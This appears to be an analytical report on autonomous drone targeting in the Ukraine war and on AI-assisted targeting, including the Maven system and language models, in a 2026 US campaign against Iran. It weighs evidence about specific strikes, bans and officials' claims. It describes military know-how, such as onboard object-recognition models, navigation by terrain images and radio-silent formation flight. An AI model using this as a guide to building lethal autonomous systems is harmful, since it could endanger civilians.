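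The deaths are harder to confirm than the flight. A pilot who arrives afterwards can see bodies and a wrecked truck, but artillery and other drones were also killing people in that area. To attribute the damage to these ten drones, someone would need pictures from just before the attack or fragments from the site, which was on the Russian side. Kokhanovskyy has published neither. Even good pictures of the aftermath would not show what the soldiers were doing when the software selected them. Mako makes the more general point that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators to check.

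The ten drones also produced few hits, and a single drone may have done all the damage if the soldiers were inside the truck. An academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that armies fight better with humans in the loop. The low hit count is weak evidence for that, since ten ordinary FPV drones would have produced only one or two hits by CSIS's 2025 figures. The fate of the other drones matters more for human control. They may have crashed or found nothing, or they may have hit something that the later flights did not spot.

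The date of the test is also unclear. Komersant Ukrainian places it about two years before June 2026 and "during the Ukrainian counteroffensive", but Ukraine's big counteroffensive, which included attacks around Bakhmut, took place in the summer and autumn of 2023. By mid-2024 the Russians were attacking, at Chasiv Yar. Either the test is nearer three years old, or it took place during a smaller Ukrainian counterattack, or the outlet was wrong to mention a counteroffensive. Without a firm date, nobody can compare the account with unit records or work out which rules applied.

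The test probably took place roughly as Kokhanovskyy described. It was technically feasible, and dev.ua mentions 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had already found and attacked vehicles without human help. It is plausible but unproven that the drones killed people.

### The carrier drone of May 2025

A year before New Scientist's report, Ukraine had announced the use of a similar system. On 29 May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, reported the first combat use of a "mother drone", a larger aircraft that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines and releases them. Fratsyvir, in *Ukraine’s AI-powered ‘mother drone’ sees first combat use, minister says*, quotes him as saying that the drones navigate with cameras and laser sensors instead of GPS, "while AI independently identifies and selects targets". Intended targets included aircraft, air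 defences and critical infrastructure. Each operation cost about $10,000, and the carrier could return for another mission if it stayed within 100 kilometres.

Taken literally, this was an official announcement of autonomous target selection in combat, but Fedorov may have meant something narrower. His statement could describe a drone that planners send to a particular airfield, where the software picks one of the parked bombers, or one that flies along a road for half an hour looking for anything that resembles a missile launcher. People make most of the choice in the first case and much less of it in the second. Fedorov was also promoting a Brave1 product, and such announcements tend to describe what a system is designed to do in favourable conditions. The sceptical assessments that CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War published that year also support a narrower reading.

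The statement is still important, because a minister presented machine selection of targets as an achievement and mentioned no rule against it.

### A ban without a published text

Several accounts say Ukraine does have such a rule, but they describe it differently. According to dev.ua, defence-industry sources told New Scientist that the government forbids using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. Mako says Ukraine prohibits AI "during the final stage of target interception", without limiting the ban to attacks on people. UNITED24 Media attributes the rule to the defence ministry and says it forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages.

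These rules would be quite different in practice. The first would let software choose a tank but not a soldier, and the third would require human verification for both. Mako's wording can't be literally correct, because lock-on guidance uses AI in the final stage of an attack, and the ministry openly promotes it. None of the accounts includes the order's number, date or text.

It is also unclear what "fully autonomous" would mean in a Ukrainian order. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomous weapons in law or policy, and that its military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". UNITED24 Media describes the ban but reports in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ban is an internal instruction or a condition in contracts. Such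 a rule can bind soldiers and companies, but a minister could probably change it without outsiders noticing.

Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, has published the closest thing to a written public rule, a booklet of guidelines for Ukrainian forces titled *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026). The booklet says that any attack with an autonomous system must remain under meaningful human control during both target selection and engagement. It recommends using these systems only where the level of civilian presence is known and people can monitor the situation continuously and have the technical means to intervene. It also says that a drone that loses its link should return to base, shut down or neutralise itself.

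Kokhanovskyy's drones, which had no link, could not have met these conditions, and the mode Svitan described does the opposite of what the last one requires. But the guidelines are advisory. Geneva Call lists the booklet as training and dissemination material and recommends it to soldiers "for study and application". The booklet's checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision on engagement, but allows a launch with unconfirmed items if a superior commander authorises it. The booklet refers to a "lack of clear regulations" on unmanned systems for the Ukrainian armed forces.

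The law of armed conflict binds Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine has joined Additional Protocol I, and its criminal code punishes war crimes. Geneva Call notes that both operators and commanders can be criminally responsible for unlawful drone attacks. These rules do not ban autonomous target selection, but a commander who launches a drone that chooses its own targets has to be able to show that the attack was lawful, which is difficult if the drone recorded nothing.

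### What officials said in 2026

Two days after New Scientist's report, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, gave Reuters an interview. *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) says that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions as a matter of principle. But Tsvok told the agency that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. He is firmer about human control in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, where he says that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons and that a person still makes the final decision.

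Fedorov, who was by then defence minister and so responsible for Tsvok's centre, put it differently that same month. In a television interview that dev.ua's *Fedorov* summarised, he said the next step was autonomy, "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them". He reasoned that Russia could not yet counter Ukraine's medium-range strikes but would learn to, and Ukraine would then need something new. He was predicting this, not ordering it, and a drone could in principle search by itself but attack only after a person approved. However, cheap drones flying through heavy jamming will often be unable to contact an operator for approval.

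In August, *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relayed a report in The Atlantic that Ukraine had planned to use drones to ground flights around Moscow, but that work on the plan had stopped in July. Two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming. A presidential official denied that the project had existed. Even if the sources are right, this is weak evidence about human control, because drones that can identify a target don't necessarily choose it.

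In August, Fedorov, who had by then left the defence ministry, said that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report on a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, includes the statement and adds that there were no reports of deaths from the Ukrainian attacks.

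Fedorov is a much better source than Kokhanovskyy. He had run the ministry until shortly before and was describing current activity, which he would have been well placed to know about. He no longer spoke for the government, though, and the summary omits what the drones were looking for, how many flew, and whether anyone could call them back. A drone that searches only for radars is much less worrying than one that searches for vehicles. Crimea also has a large civilian population, unlike the ruined ground around Chasiv Yar. The absence of reported deaths is mildly reassuring at best, since Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the sites and people on the ground may be unable to tell such a drone from an ordinary one.

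In September, after Fedorov had left, the ministry announced its guidance trials and repeated its earlier wording that a person decides to strike. The statement was about lock-on guidance, so it neither confirmed nor denied the Crimea tests.

Other senior Ukrainians sounded less comfortable. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, warned that humanity was gradually losing control over AI in combat and called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned in October that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year. Both men's own side is developing the technology, so they appear to think that it is dangerous but that Ukraine cannot leave it to Russia.

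### The argument from self-defence

The Ukrainian case for going ahead begins with Russia's advantage in number of soldiers. Yevgeny Ievlev, a Ukrainian serviceman, told Komersant Ukrainian that drones had greatly reduced the effect of that advantage. Jamming could restore it, and at long range the curve of the earth can block the radio signal even without jamming. Konstantin Kryvolap, an aviation expert, conceded to the same outlet that letting AI decide on the use of force would make no sense in peacetime, but argued that in wartime it lets Ukraine strike when jammers stop the operator from doing so. UN talks have gone on for years without producing a treaty, and it is unreasonable to expect a country under invasion to wait for them to finish.

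Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. He also thinks the human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* raises a similar worry about Ukraine, that safeguards may exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. If that is right, removing the operator would reduce human control less than it seems to.

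That last step doesn't follow. If operators approve too many targets too quickly, that is a reason to give them fewer targets or more time. Even a hurried pilot sometimes sees that the men beside the lorry are civilians, which nobody can do if the drone has no link to its operator.

Under international law, the right of self-defence determines whether Ukraine may fight, and a separate body of law governs how. Those rules bind the attacked country as much as the attacker, and they were written for wars in which both sides believed they were fighting for survival. Hoskins may well be right about what states will do, but that doesn't make an attack lawful. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that clarity about such weapons was plainly needed.

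The argument also justifies less in practice than its defenders need, because lock-on guidance and fibre-optic cables already defeat much of the jamming while leaving the choice of target to a pilot. Autonomous selection helps mainly where no pilot can see the target in time, such as deep behind the front. Ukraine could make a reasonable case for using it there against radars and missile launchers. The case for using it against soldiers three kilometres from the front line, where piloted drones fly every day, is much weaker.

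Geneva Call warns that unclear rules could damage Ukraine's international standing, which matters because Ukraine depends on foreign support. Britain's defence ministry helps to fund Tsvok's department, according to Newsday, and the ministry's own policy requires human involvement in attacks. Mako argues that the first state to make autonomous killing normal will change what every other state expects to be allowed to do. Defenders can answer that Russia is testing such drones anyway. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance for drones, told LB.ua that nobody can stop the development now. His company sells the technology, but he may be right that development will continue. Even then, Ukraine could decide without a treaty what its own drones may attack and put those rules in writing.

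### Whether rule and practice still match

The answer depends on which version of the rule is the real one. The table applies three versions to the cases, assuming Kokhanovskyy's and Fedorov's descriptions are accurate. The Geneva Call guidelines came out after the first two cases, so for those cases the table shows only whether the conduct would meet the guidelines.

| Version of the rule | Test near Chasiv Yar | Carrier drone, 2025 | Crimea tests, 2026 |
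|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the final stage of attacks on people (dev.ua) | Breach, if the rule was already in force | Permitted if the drones attack only equipment | Depends on the targets |
| A person must verify every target (UNITED24 Media) | Breach, if the rule was already in force | Breach, if the rule was already in force | Breach, unless the ministry granted an exemption |
| Human control over selection and engagement, advisory (Geneva Call) | Does not meet it | Meets it only if someone can watch and intervene | Meets it only if someone can watch and intervene |

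Kokhanovskyy said that existing restrictions stalled his project. This suggests the ban had some effect, and it is the best evidence that Ukraine enforces any rule. The official statement that a person decides also appears to be true for everyday strikes with lock-on guidance, though distance and poor pictures make those decisions less reliable.

The Crimea tests are harder to reconcile with the ban. They would comply with the narrow version if the drones attack only equipment with nobody inside or beside it, but a drone without a link cannot report whether anyone is there. Under the broader version, the armed forces either broke the ministry's rule or had its permission to depart from it. Permission seems more likely, because the man who disclosed the tests had recently run the ministry. The ministry could disclose whether the tests exclude people as targets, and who approves each flight,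 without telling Russia much that would help its air defences. If Fedorov is right, a human still makes the final decision in most Ukrainian drone strikes, but no longer in all of them.

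## The Russian drone strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026

Russia has also been flying drones that select at least some of their own targets, and one of them apparently killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. It exploded near a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which is within range of cheap Russian attack drones. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that nobody was piloting the drone and that its software had chosen the final target.

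Officials at first described an ordinary strike. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said a drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars. That evening, the news site Holovne v Ukraini reported the emergency service's count of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the Times's later account, in which the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

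Both descriptions could fit one explosion, since a blast beside the station might well damage cars on the forecourt. But the news agency UNN reported that Russian drones attacked several petrol stations in the city that morning. The emergency service also put the deadly strike in the morning, while Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* put it in the afternoon. The forensic findings therefore depend on whether investigators matched the wreckage to the right explosion.

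### What each piece of evidence can prove

The drone was a Molniya, a plywood aircraft that an operator normally flies by radio. The investigators found no antenna on the drones they examined. Without one, no pilot could have used radio to pick an aiming point or call off the attack. Software may have picked the aiming point, or someone may have set a fixed point before launch. A pilot could also have controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna. Russia was already testing a Molniya of that kind, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). A spool of cable in the wreckage would identify such a drone.

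Ukrainian air defence officials also said that the drone had flown in a group of about six and that none of them had transmitted anything. This is the most useful evidence about the fatal drone itself, because it comes from observing the group in flight. Nobody can steer a drone by eye if it sends no video. Receivers can miss a signal on an unexpected frequency, but they are less likely to miss signals from the whole group. Together with the missing antenna, the radio silence is strong evidence that nobody could have stopped the attack, but it does not show how the drone found its target.

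Investigators found a Jetson Orin inside the drones, a small robotics computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. The computer can recognise objects in live video, but a drone without satellite navigation would also need one to find its way, so its presence does not show that the drones used it to recognise targets. Ukrainian intelligence reported the same module in a Russian cruise missile that August.

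The computer held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. The images are evidence of a human decision, because somebody had to plan the route and load them. If they cover a route to the petrol station, they would help confirm that planners chose it.

The code is the best evidence that a machine selected the target. The module was unencrypted, so the experts could read it, and they said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Propane tanks were reportedly among them. A drone flying to a fixed point would not need such a list. Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that these drones usually run YOLOv5, a freely available program that draws boxes around objects in a picture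 and gives each a label and a confidence score.

A list of target types cannot show which object the software picked on 6 July. Investigators would need a log or saved images from the flight to determine that. It is reasonable to infer from the code and the destination that the drone was heading for propane tanks, but Meduza gives the tanks only as an example of what such a drone might select at a petrol station.

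### How far to trust the investigators

The investigators are Ukrainian, and they did not show the Times's reporters the fatal drone. Officials let the reporters photograph the computers inside two other AI-equipped drones that had failed to explode, but, as Meduza points out, the article does not show the remains of the fatal one. Officials say they examined it and read its computer, but outsiders have only their word for that. Russia launches up to ten Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, and many have ordinary radio links, so the investigators could in principle have attributed the deaths to the wrong version, though the radio silence makes this unlikely.

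Ukraine benefits from publicity about Western chips in Russian weapons, but its officials clearly did not invent this drone to explain the deaths at the petrol station. On 3 July, before the strike, Beskrestnov wrote that Russian forces had started using an autonomous Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Three days after the strike, Euromaidan Press covered the first confirmed shoot-down of one. Beskrestnov said it carried a circuit that would blow it up if anyone opened the top cover, which may be why its designers did not use encryption.

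Beskrestnov is less reliable on how common the drones are. He told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, but a 2026 study by the think tank CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, gives about 2,200 launches of the main model in September 2025. Either Russia had increased its launches more than tenfold in under a year, or he was also counting other drones. His phrase "en masse" is also hard to reconcile with the Times's description of the system as experimental.

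Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike as of late August, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, so there was no Russian account to compare with the Ukrainian one.

On this evidence, the drone very likely had no pilot and likely carried software for choosing a target. It is much less certain what the software had chosen when the drone hit the wall.

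### Who chose the petrol station

People made most of the decisions in this attack. They decided to send drones at a petrol station in a city, loaded the route, chose which objects the software would look for, and launched the drone with no way to recall it. The software was then to find a target at the station. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments name Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main operator of the AI version of the drone, alongside Rubicon, an elite drone unit.

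Some accounts leave out the Russian planners and attribute the whole attack to the drone. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". The Times found that people selected the station and that the drone crashed before reaching its target.

It is also doubtful that machine selection caused these three deaths. The drone hit a wall that neither the planners nor the software had aimed at. A drone flying to a fixed point could have hit the same building, and software that picked a different object at the station might have done no less harm. A pilot with a clear picture would probably have avoided the wall, but would then have attacked a petrol station with cars and people on its grounds.

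Russian forces attacked many petrol stations that summer. UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia* reported that a drone strike on another station in the city injured a 23-year-old woman. UNN also reported that a strike on 9 July killed one person and injured three. On 28 July, Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026) described "a campaign of attacks on gas stations". Russian commanders endangered the people at these stations by choosing to attack them, regardless of what guided the drones.

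A petrol station is normally a civilian object. Under Additional Protocol I, which binds Russia, it becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Russia could argue that the station fuelled army vehicles, but the attack would still have to satisfy the rules on precautions and proportionality. None of the accounts of this strike mentions soldiers or military vehicles at the station. A human authorised the attack, but that alone did nothing to protect civilians.

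Without a pilot, nobody could have noticed the people and turned the drone away, though a Russian pilot might not have done so. The people below also had less warning. Portable detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and Beskrestnov warned residents that a detector "no longer saves you".

Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon under the US definition depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, the operators selected it and the software only determined which part to hit, which would arguably make the weapon semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. Treating the tank as the target seems better if the drone could have attacked any tank it recognised, including one in a neighbouring yard, and less so if the program confined the search to the station's grounds. The public findings do not show whether it did.

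### From the V2U to the Molniya

Russia seems to have developed this kind of targeting on another drone, the V2U, which also uses Jetson Orin. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region* reports the same description from a Ukrainian air assault corps that had shot one down near Pokrovsk.

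In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that the V2U was autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets without human help. CSIS found that V2Us captured that June and July contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, so an operator may have been able to send them instructions. V2Us recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications, which makes the case for their autonomy much stronger.

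CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. The study treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target as a group. But V2Us captured a month or two later still had modems, so unless these seven were different, an operator watching the video could have seen the gathering and redirected them. The drones may well have acted autonomously, but their behaviour alone cannot establish it.

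CSIS thinks V2Us may keep formation by recognising markings painted on each other's wings, which would let six or seven fly together without radio. The group over Zaporizhzhia was about that size and also radio-silent. Beskrestnov also told NV that the Molniya's system looked very similar to the V2U's, and that Russia had spent several years trying to train the network.

The evidence is thinner for the MS001, an upgraded version of the long-range Shahed. *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a 2025 LinkedIn post in which the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov called it a "digital predator" that finds targets, picks the most valuable and strikes "without external commands". But his list of its parts includes satellite navigation and a radio modem. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered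 Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) reported that wreckage from June 2025 had a camera and an AI module but also a direct radio control system. Those parts are at least as consistent with a drone steered remotely. A year later Beskrestnov still described AI targeting on Shaheds as "only a matter of time", which suggests that the MS001 had not been choosing its own targets since 2025.

The Molniya matters more than either of these because it is cheap. Volunteers first built it in garages, and CSIS puts the initial cost at about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. The versions that CSIS studied had only lock-on guidance. The operator chose the target, and the guidance tracked it by movement and contrast but could not distinguish a tank from a bus. The 2026 version therefore shifts target selection from the operator to the drone. Ukraine says Russia began testing this version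 in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026.

Operators can also give such drones less specific instructions than they did on 6 July. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says that an operator can send a drone in a certain direction, show it what a warehouse looks like and tell it to attack the first one it detects. The operator then chooses only the type of building, and the software selects which one to attack. He also said that V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. If those drones had similar instructions, nobody picked the individual stations, and the software had a larger role than it did in Zaporizhzhia.

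### What Russia says about human control

Russian policy sets few limits on such weapons. According to CSIS, a government concept for regulating AI, drafted in August 2025, includes respect for human autonomy and a prohibition on harming people. But the draft law the government proposed in March 2026 exempts defence and security uses, so it would not restrict the Molniya even if it came into force as planned in September 2027.

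President Vladimir Putin has ordered that Russia's next ten-year armament programme make large-scale use of AI. The programme is classified, so it might contain unpublished rules on human approval. Russia has made fewer public promises about human control than Ukraine or the NATO countries, so it is harder to accuse of breaking its own rules. The main standard for judging it is therefore the law of armed conflict.

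### Which killing was first

Accounts differed on what was new about the Zaporizhzhia strike. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) made the broader claim that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, Tom's Hardware had called Kokhanovskyy's account of the attack near Chasiv Yar the most compelling evidence yet that an AI had killed people at its sole discretion, and Small Wars Journal had made a similar claim, qualified with "if true".

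One older candidate comes from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone.

| Event | Reported victims | What would make it a first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones, Libya, 2020 | Retreating fighters; no confirmed deaths | Earliest reported attack on people by such drones | No proof that the drones chose targets themselves or killed anyone |
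| Test near Chasiv Yar, 2023 or 2024 | Two Russian soldiers | Software sent to find and kill soldiers | One drone-maker's account |
| V2U group, May 2025 | Civilians near the target; deaths unclear | Earlier Russian attack near civilians | An operator may have been involved |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Three civilians | Named victims and physical evidence | The drone hit a wall, and software had not chosen the victims |

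If a first autonomous killing means that software picked out a person and killed them, the Zaporizhzhia strike doesn't qualify, because the software was probably looking for propane tanks. The Chasiv Yar test would qualify if Kokhanovskyy's account is true. If it is enough that nobody could intervene at the moment of death, landmines were killing people that way long before AI. Semafor's phrase is similarly ambiguous, because no human was in the loop when the drone crashed, but people had approved an attack on that station.

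Bondar's claim is the easiest to defend, though it depends heavily on the word "documented". The CSIS study says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Casualties can mean injuries, so this doesn't contradict Bondar's claim. If any of those people died, Zaporizhzhia was only the first such case for which investigators had this much evidence.

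## AI-assisted targeting in the US campaign against Iran

In the US air and missile campaign against Iran, the most important targeting software ran in headquarters, rather than on board the weapon as in the Molniya. Staff used it to find possible targets, rank them and match them to weapons. The campaign, called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials say that people made the final decision on what to strike, which is probably true, but this does not establish how long those people had to decide or what they could see apart from the software's conclusions.

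### From raw intelligence to an approved target

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could scan drone video for its analysts. By March 2026 every US regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

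CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of how Maven works, drawing on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If a drone films a missile launcher beside a road, a computer-vision program recognises the launcher, labels it and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst checks the label and can compare it with other intelligence on the same map, such as radar data or intercepted signals. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024.

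If staff want to attack the launcher, Maven shows which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the result on video. Demonstrations are probably tidier than work in a headquarters at war, but they show which steps involve people.

| Step | What the software can do | What a person must do |
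|---|---|---|
| Collect intelligence | Combine many sources on one map | Nothing for each item |
| Detect and label | Mark objects that may be targets | Check the label |
| Nominate | Rank possible targets and estimate civilian harm | Put the target forward for attack |
| Approve | Display the information about the target | Decide whether to strike |
| Assign a weapon | Propose and rank the options | Choose one and send the order |
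| Assess | Help to judge the damage | Decide whether to strike again |

The approval usually comes from a three-star general or admiral who commands one component of the force, such as its aircraft, Jack Shanahan said at a Council on Foreign Relations event published as *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Directive 3000.09 does not appear to cover software that only advises, so the human steps in the table depend mostly on the command's own targeting procedures.

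*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes such software as performing separate tasks that people connect, rather than turning raw data into a finished, approved target. These tasks include estimating collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. A commander could therefore be looking at a label, a ranking and an estimate of who else might die, all produced by software. If all three rely on the same outdated record, their agreement should not increase the commander's confidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly attributes the trouble to incomplete or outdated data across the whole workflow as well as to the AI's own error rate.

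Maven's labels have been unreliable in the past. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

Maven also removes handovers. Stanley said in March that staff used to work in eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". This was slow and surely introduced copying errors, but each handover also gave someone else a chance to notice that a target looked wrong. Missy Ryan, a journalist at The Atlantic who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations event, asked whether the military was now automating such moments of doubt, but there is little public detail with which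 to answer her.

### What Claude reportedly added

Claude is a large language model, a program that can answer questions in ordinary English and summarise documents. Its developer, Anthropic, announced a partnership with Palantir in November 2024 to bring it to classified networks. CSIS says that it has powered Maven's language features since then. (The Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude in 2026, after a dispute over contract terms.)

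Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role, in which commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

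These functions are harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can verify by looking at the picture. A ranking by strategic importance depends on which documents the model used and how much weight it gave them. To check it properly, an analyst would have to read much of the same material, which would use up the time the model had saved. Language models also sometimes invent facts and citations. Even if every item on the list is a lawful target, the ranking influences which ones staff examine first and which they never get to.

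It is uncertain how much of this happened in Iran. Press reports say that US forces used Claude through Maven in the war. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", without naming any, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Batir, who left government in 2025, was describing what such models can do. Palantir's 2023 demonstration of a battlefield AI assistant used an imaginary scenario.

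In June, Stanley credited a different model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a sworn statement reported by Air Force Times, he said that Grok was deployed in Maven and that Maven had enabled US forces to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours, which he called a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. His statement is hard to reconcile with what Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters. Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch on other models in classified systems.

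Stanley wrote the statement to support a legal effort to protect a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had reason to emphasise Grok's importance. He did not explain how operators used it. Despite its dramatic headline, eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. The statement is decent evidence that Maven contained Grok by June, but it only weakly supports the claim that Grok helped to choose targets in the first four days of the war.

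### How fast the campaign went

The early counts come from Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and from a video update by Cooper, cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On 8 April, the White House published the total for the first 38 days. The table's last column is a rough calculation because most of the counts are minimums.

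| Date | Targets struck so far | Source of the count | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | Bloomberg Government, reporting on Central Command | 1,000 |
| 5 March | More than 2,000 | Bloomberg Government, reporting on Central Command | 250 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | Central Command update | 580 |
| About 6 April | More than 13,000 | White House | 290 |

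These figures count the targets that US forces struck, not how many of them software found. As others repeated the numbers, they described AI's role in stronger terms. The White House said only that the military had struck 13,000 targets. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" US forces to strike them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations of 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". Readers could easily take this to mean that AI generated 13,000 targets, which no official count supports.

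A strike can count as "enabled" by Maven whether people or software found the target. For example, Maven could display an Iranian command bunker that analysts had had on file for ten years and match it with a bomber. Software would contribute much more to a strike in which a computer-vision program spotted a launcher that nobody knew about and the launcher was destroyed an hour later. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets, so some targets probably began as software detections or recommendations, but the proportion is unknown.

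Stanley told Congress that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same testimony, he said that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. Both could be true if the seconds refer to one task, such as searching the data, and the hours to a longer process that includes people. Cooper also said that AI could reduce some "processes" to seconds, but neither man said that a commander approves a target that quickly.

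CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven but doesn't give the earlier figure. Cooper described the campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he was comparing targets per day, US forces had managed around 500 a day without Maven, and the increase would be about twofold. But he may have been comparing aircraft or bombs. The tenfold figure might also describe the software's speed, since an intelligence official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold increase. Without a published baseline, the tenfold figure is a poor guide to how much the workload of the people reviewing targets has grown.

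### How much review a thousand targets need

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of human attention, because many people can review targets at once, and they can review deliberate targets long before the war starts.

If each target needs 20 minutes of review and all the review takes place on the day of the strikes, a thousand targets need about 333 person-hours. That requires 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or 28 people working 12-hour shifts. The review times in the table are assumptions because the Pentagon has not published real ones, and the number of reviewers is rounded up.

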